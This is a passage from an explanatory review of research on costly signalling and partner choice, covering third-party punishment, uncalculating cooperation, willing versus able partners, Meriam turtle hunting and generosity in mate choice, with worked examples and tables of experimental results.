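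In an experiment by Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues, two chimpanzees each offered some of their grapes to another, which could accept only one offer. A proposer was more likely to raise its offer over a session if it had a rival (57 per cent) than if it had none (37 per cent). But the total offered was no higher with a rival, because proposers with rivals started lower, at 2.3 grapes instead of 3.5. They raised their offers mainly after a rejection. The proposers were competing to be chosen, but the chimpanzee choosing between them could see what it would get and didn't have to infer anybody's type.

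### Punishing as a sign of trustworthiness

In the 2001 model, punishing others advertises the punisher's quality. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016) that punishing someone who has cheated a stranger can also show that the punisher is not a cheat.

In Jordan and colleagues' model, a chooser decides whether to accept a signaller as a partner. Trustworthy signallers do best by reciprocating trust, and exploitative ones do best by abusing it. Punishing is easy for some signallers of each type, but more often for the trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons for this difference. First, punishment protects people from future harm, and victims or leaders may reward it. Whatever makes a person benefit from honesty should also increase those rewards. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect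 them against revenge.

Suppose that half of the signallers are trustworthy, and that a chooser gains 2 from a trustworthy partner and loses 4 from an exploitative one. Accepting everyone would lose 1 on average, so without a signal choosers accept nobody. Now suppose that punishing is easy for 40 per cent of trustworthy signallers and 10 per cent of exploitative ones, and that people punish only when it's easy. Four in five punishers are then trustworthy, so accepting a punisher gains 0.8 on average. Only two in five non-punishers are trustworthy, so accepting one loses 1.6 on average. Choosers therefore accept only punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for those who find it easy.

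Punishing loses its value as a signal if signallers can also show their type by helping. Suppose that helping is easy for 80 per cent of trustworthy signallers and 10 per cent of exploitative ones, whether or not they find punishing easy. Someone who finds punishing easy but helping hard then has only a 47 per cent chance of being trustworthy, and a chooser needs a chance above two thirds to accept a partner. Someone who finds helping easy but punishing hard has an 84 per cent chance. Choosers do best to look at helping and ignore punishing, so signallers no longer punish to impress them. Punishing also became rarer as helping became more informative in Jordan and colleagues' simulations, which used the same figures for punishing.

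The experimenters tested this online with about 400 pairs of people in each of three conditions. Signallers could punish a selfish player, share money with a stranger, or do both in separate games. A chooser who knew what the signaller had done then decided how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the signaller decided how much to return. The table shows how many signallers performed each act, and the difference in percentage points between those who did and those who didn't.

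| | Punishing, when it was the only signal | Punishing, when helping was possible | Helping, when punishing was possible | Helping, when it was the only signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who did it | 41% | 30% | 82% | 81% |
| Extra money that choosers sent them | 16 points | 4 points | 37 points | 39 points |
| Extra money that they returned | 8 points | none | 22 points | 25 points |

These results support the predictions that observers prefer people who perform the act and that such people behave better later, but they don't test the prediction about costs. Everyone could punish on the same terms, so if trustworthy people found it easier, it was because of feelings or habits they brought with them. Jordan and colleagues measured how much people returned, but not how hard they found it to punish.

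Batistoni and colleagues also found that punishing was the weaker signal, though their third parties could never choose between punishing and helping. When two punishers had spent different amounts, bystanders chose the one who had spent more in 36 of 56 cases, much less often than with helpers. People who spent more on either act returned more in the trust game. But those who spent nothing on helping were less trustworthy than those who spent nothing on punishing, probably because 58 per cent of people didn't punish at all. Punishing may also be harder to interpret because some people do it out of spite.

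Batistoni and colleagues think this supports partner choice over indirect reciprocity, because bystanders relied more on the more informative act. That's a reasonable reading, but people who reward good deeds might also prefer someone who gave money to a victim over someone who took money from a cheat.

Punishment should lose its value as a signal if punishers profit from it, because then everyone finds it easy to punish. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), paying third parties to punish reduced cooperation in some experiments. These experiments didn't test signalling, so cooperation may have fallen for another reason. In one, 399 people who depended on another player's generosity could choose whether a punisher would watch that player, and what kind. The most popular choice was a paid punisher, which 42.5 per cent chose, so people may not notice that payment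 makes punishment less effective.

### Helping without counting the cost

People often help without working out whether helping will benefit them, and so sometimes help when it doesn't. *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) presents experimental evidence that people do this partly for their reputation.

Suppose a favour usually costs 1 but costs 10 one time in ten. A friend who checks the cost first and helps only when it is 1 gives up 0.9 per request on average, while a friend who always helps without checking gives up 1.9. Not checking is therefore worthwhile only for someone who gains at least 1 per request from the extra trust. People who expect to eventually let their partners down gain less from that trust, so helping without checking could separate the types even though a favour costs everyone the same.

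### Willing partners and able ones

A generous act can reveal that someone has a lot to give or that they are inclined to share it, and most experiments can't separate the two. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, made people choose between wealth and fairness. In their online experiment, some players had $2.50 and others $0.50, and each gave away either half of the money or a fifth. The givers didn't know that anyone would judge them. Choosers then picked one of two givers to receive money from in a second round. They knew the chance that the rich giver and the poor one would swap fortunes, which was either 10 or 50 per cent.

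| Choice | Chance of a swap | Expected gift from the rich partner | Expected gift from the poor partner | Preferred the rich partner | Preferred the poor partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | 10% | $1.15 | $0.35 | 79% | 9% |
| Rich and stingy, or poor and fair | 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37% | 49% |
| Rich and stingy, or poor and fair | 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12% | 74% |

When both partners were equally fair, choosers preferred the richer one. In the middle row, however, more people preferred the poor, fair partner (49 per cent) than the rich, stingy one (37 per cent), who would probably have given them 11 cents more. That gap could be due to chance, but a selfish chooser would have had no reason to pick the poor partner. Fairness also predicted later behaviour well, since 268 of the 298 givers gave the same share both times.

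Raihani and Barclay suggest that some choosers were punishing the stingy player by refusing to play with them. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, propose that choosing a willing partner over an able one is itself a signal. In their model, partners meet repeatedly, able partners give more in each round, and willing partners stay longer. For example, an able partner might give 5 a round and stay for two rounds on average, while a willing one gives 3 and stays for five. Cooperating costs 1 a round, and a defector gains only in the first round because its partner then stops cooperating.

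| | With the able partner | With the willing partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 | 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 |
| Defector | 5 | 3 |

A cooperator gains 2 by choosing the willing partner, and a defector loses 2 by doing so. As in Zapechelnyuk and Zultan's model, the length of the relationship is enough to separate the types. Choosing the able partner reveals less. If able partners stayed for three rounds, a cooperator would earn 12 with an able partner and would choose one too.

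Dhaliwal and colleagues tested the idea in nine experiments, seven of them registered in advance. People who chose a willing partner over a more able one gave more in a money game and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. Observers preferred them as partners, even when the observers had chosen the able partner for themselves. This could also explain why people say they value kindness in their friends more than they seem to when choosing them, since they can praise kindness without giving up a more useful partner.

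### Hunters who give their catch away

Smith and Bliege Bird (2000), in *Turtle hunting and tombstone opening*, studied the Meriam, who live on Mer, an island of about 430 people in Australia's Torres Strait. After a death, the family holds a series of feasts that ends some years later with the unveiling of a tombstone. Everyone on the island may come, and attendance can reach 200. Families often ask hunters to supply turtles, each yielding about 50 kilograms of meat.

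For half the year, turtles come ashore to lay eggs, and women, children and older men can collect the turtles from the beach. For the other half, a crew has to go 16 to 20 kilometres out to sea. A leader finds the turtles and directs the boat, and younger men jump into the water to catch them. The hunters buy their own fuel, at about 60 Australian dollars per boat, and hand over the whole catch. Smith and Bliege Bird recorded 54 turtles that hunters delivered to feasts, and none of the hunters claimed a share as payment.

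Reciprocity explains this sharing no better than it explains food sharing among the Ache and the Hadza. The hunters seem to want an audience. They go out to the distant reefs only when there is a feast, so they put the most into hunting when they keep none of the meat. People also know who the good hunters are. When Smith and Bliege Bird asked 18 men to name the best hunters, three hunters received 38 per cent of the 54 nominations.

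The evidence that hunting is easier for abler men is indirect. Of 97 men aged 16 to 50, only 15 went on the long-distance hunts in a year, while 65 men collected turtles during the nesting season. We would expect this if the hunts demand unusual strength and skill, but also if only a few men had boats, money for fuel or relatives willing to train them.

It's also unclear what the hunters gain. They were no more likely than other men to be named as valuable allies, although allies are among the main benefits in the 2001 model. None of the 13 women Smith and Bliege Bird interviewed gave hunting as a reason for choosing a man, and twelve wanted a husband who was hard-working or kind. Older men, though, thought hunting impressed a woman's parents, and younger ones thought it made elders listen to them. In preliminary figures, hunters, especially leaders, had more children than other men of the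 same age. Even if these figures are right, hunting may not be the reason, because strong and capable men might have had more children even if they hadn't hunted for feasts.

Turtle hunting seems mostly to advertise ability. A study of the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, comes closer to testing disposition. In 2015, Bliege Bird and Power found that the people who shared the largest part of their catch, rather than the best hunters, were the most central in the social network. According to Raihani and Barclay, these sharers also had more cooperative hunting partners. This matches the choices people make in the laboratory, but among partners they live and work with. The study doesn't show whether the sharing or the central position came first, since someone with many friends also has more people to share with.

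### Being too generous

Bhogal, Farrelly and colleagues (2020) found in *The role of altruistic costs in human mate choice* that the most generous person was not the most attractive, which is evidence that a larger sacrifice does not always mean a better partner. They showed 262 heterosexual students a video of someone of the opposite sex dividing £100 with another person, and the students rated the divider's attractiveness from 1 to 5.

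| Amount given away | Men's rating of a woman | Women's rating of a man |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| £50 | 2.26 | 3.51 |
| £80 | 2.26 | 2.60 |

Women preferred a man who gave half to one who gave more, while men showed no preference between the two amounts. Bhogal and colleagues had expected both sexes to have a preference, with a stronger one in women. They report the same preference for moderate generosity in two further experiments, which included short written scenarios. They conclude that people want a partner who is kind enough rather than as kind as possible, and that generosity shows how someone will behave as a partner or parent rather than how good their genes are.

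The experiment tests disposition better than it tests ability. Everyone in the videos had the same £100, so giving more of it away couldn't show that they had more. A Meriam hunter who brings in two turtles instead of one does show something about his skill. Viewers could also rate a man lower for giving away £80 because he might do the same with the household's money, or because he might be trying too hard. Roberts and colleagues note that open displays of generosity can make the giver look calculating, and that some people hide their good deeds.

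Bhogal and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the experiment in which bystanders almost always chose the more generous of two helpers. But those helpers spent only about a third of their money on average, so many of the more generous ones may have given no more than a fair share. Observers may reward generosity up to about a fair share and be less impressed by anything beyond it. If so, competition for partners would stop well before people gave away all they could afford.

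Some people who compete through kindness may also be the wrong partners. Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Kill them with kindness*, surveyed 103 women about how often they used kindness to compete. Those who did so more often scored much higher on Machiavellianism and lower on agreeableness, the opposite of the pattern among people who chose willing partners. The sample was small and the behaviour was self-reported. The survey also didn't measure what the kindness cost the women, so it can't show whether manipulative people find kindness harder to keep up than others do.
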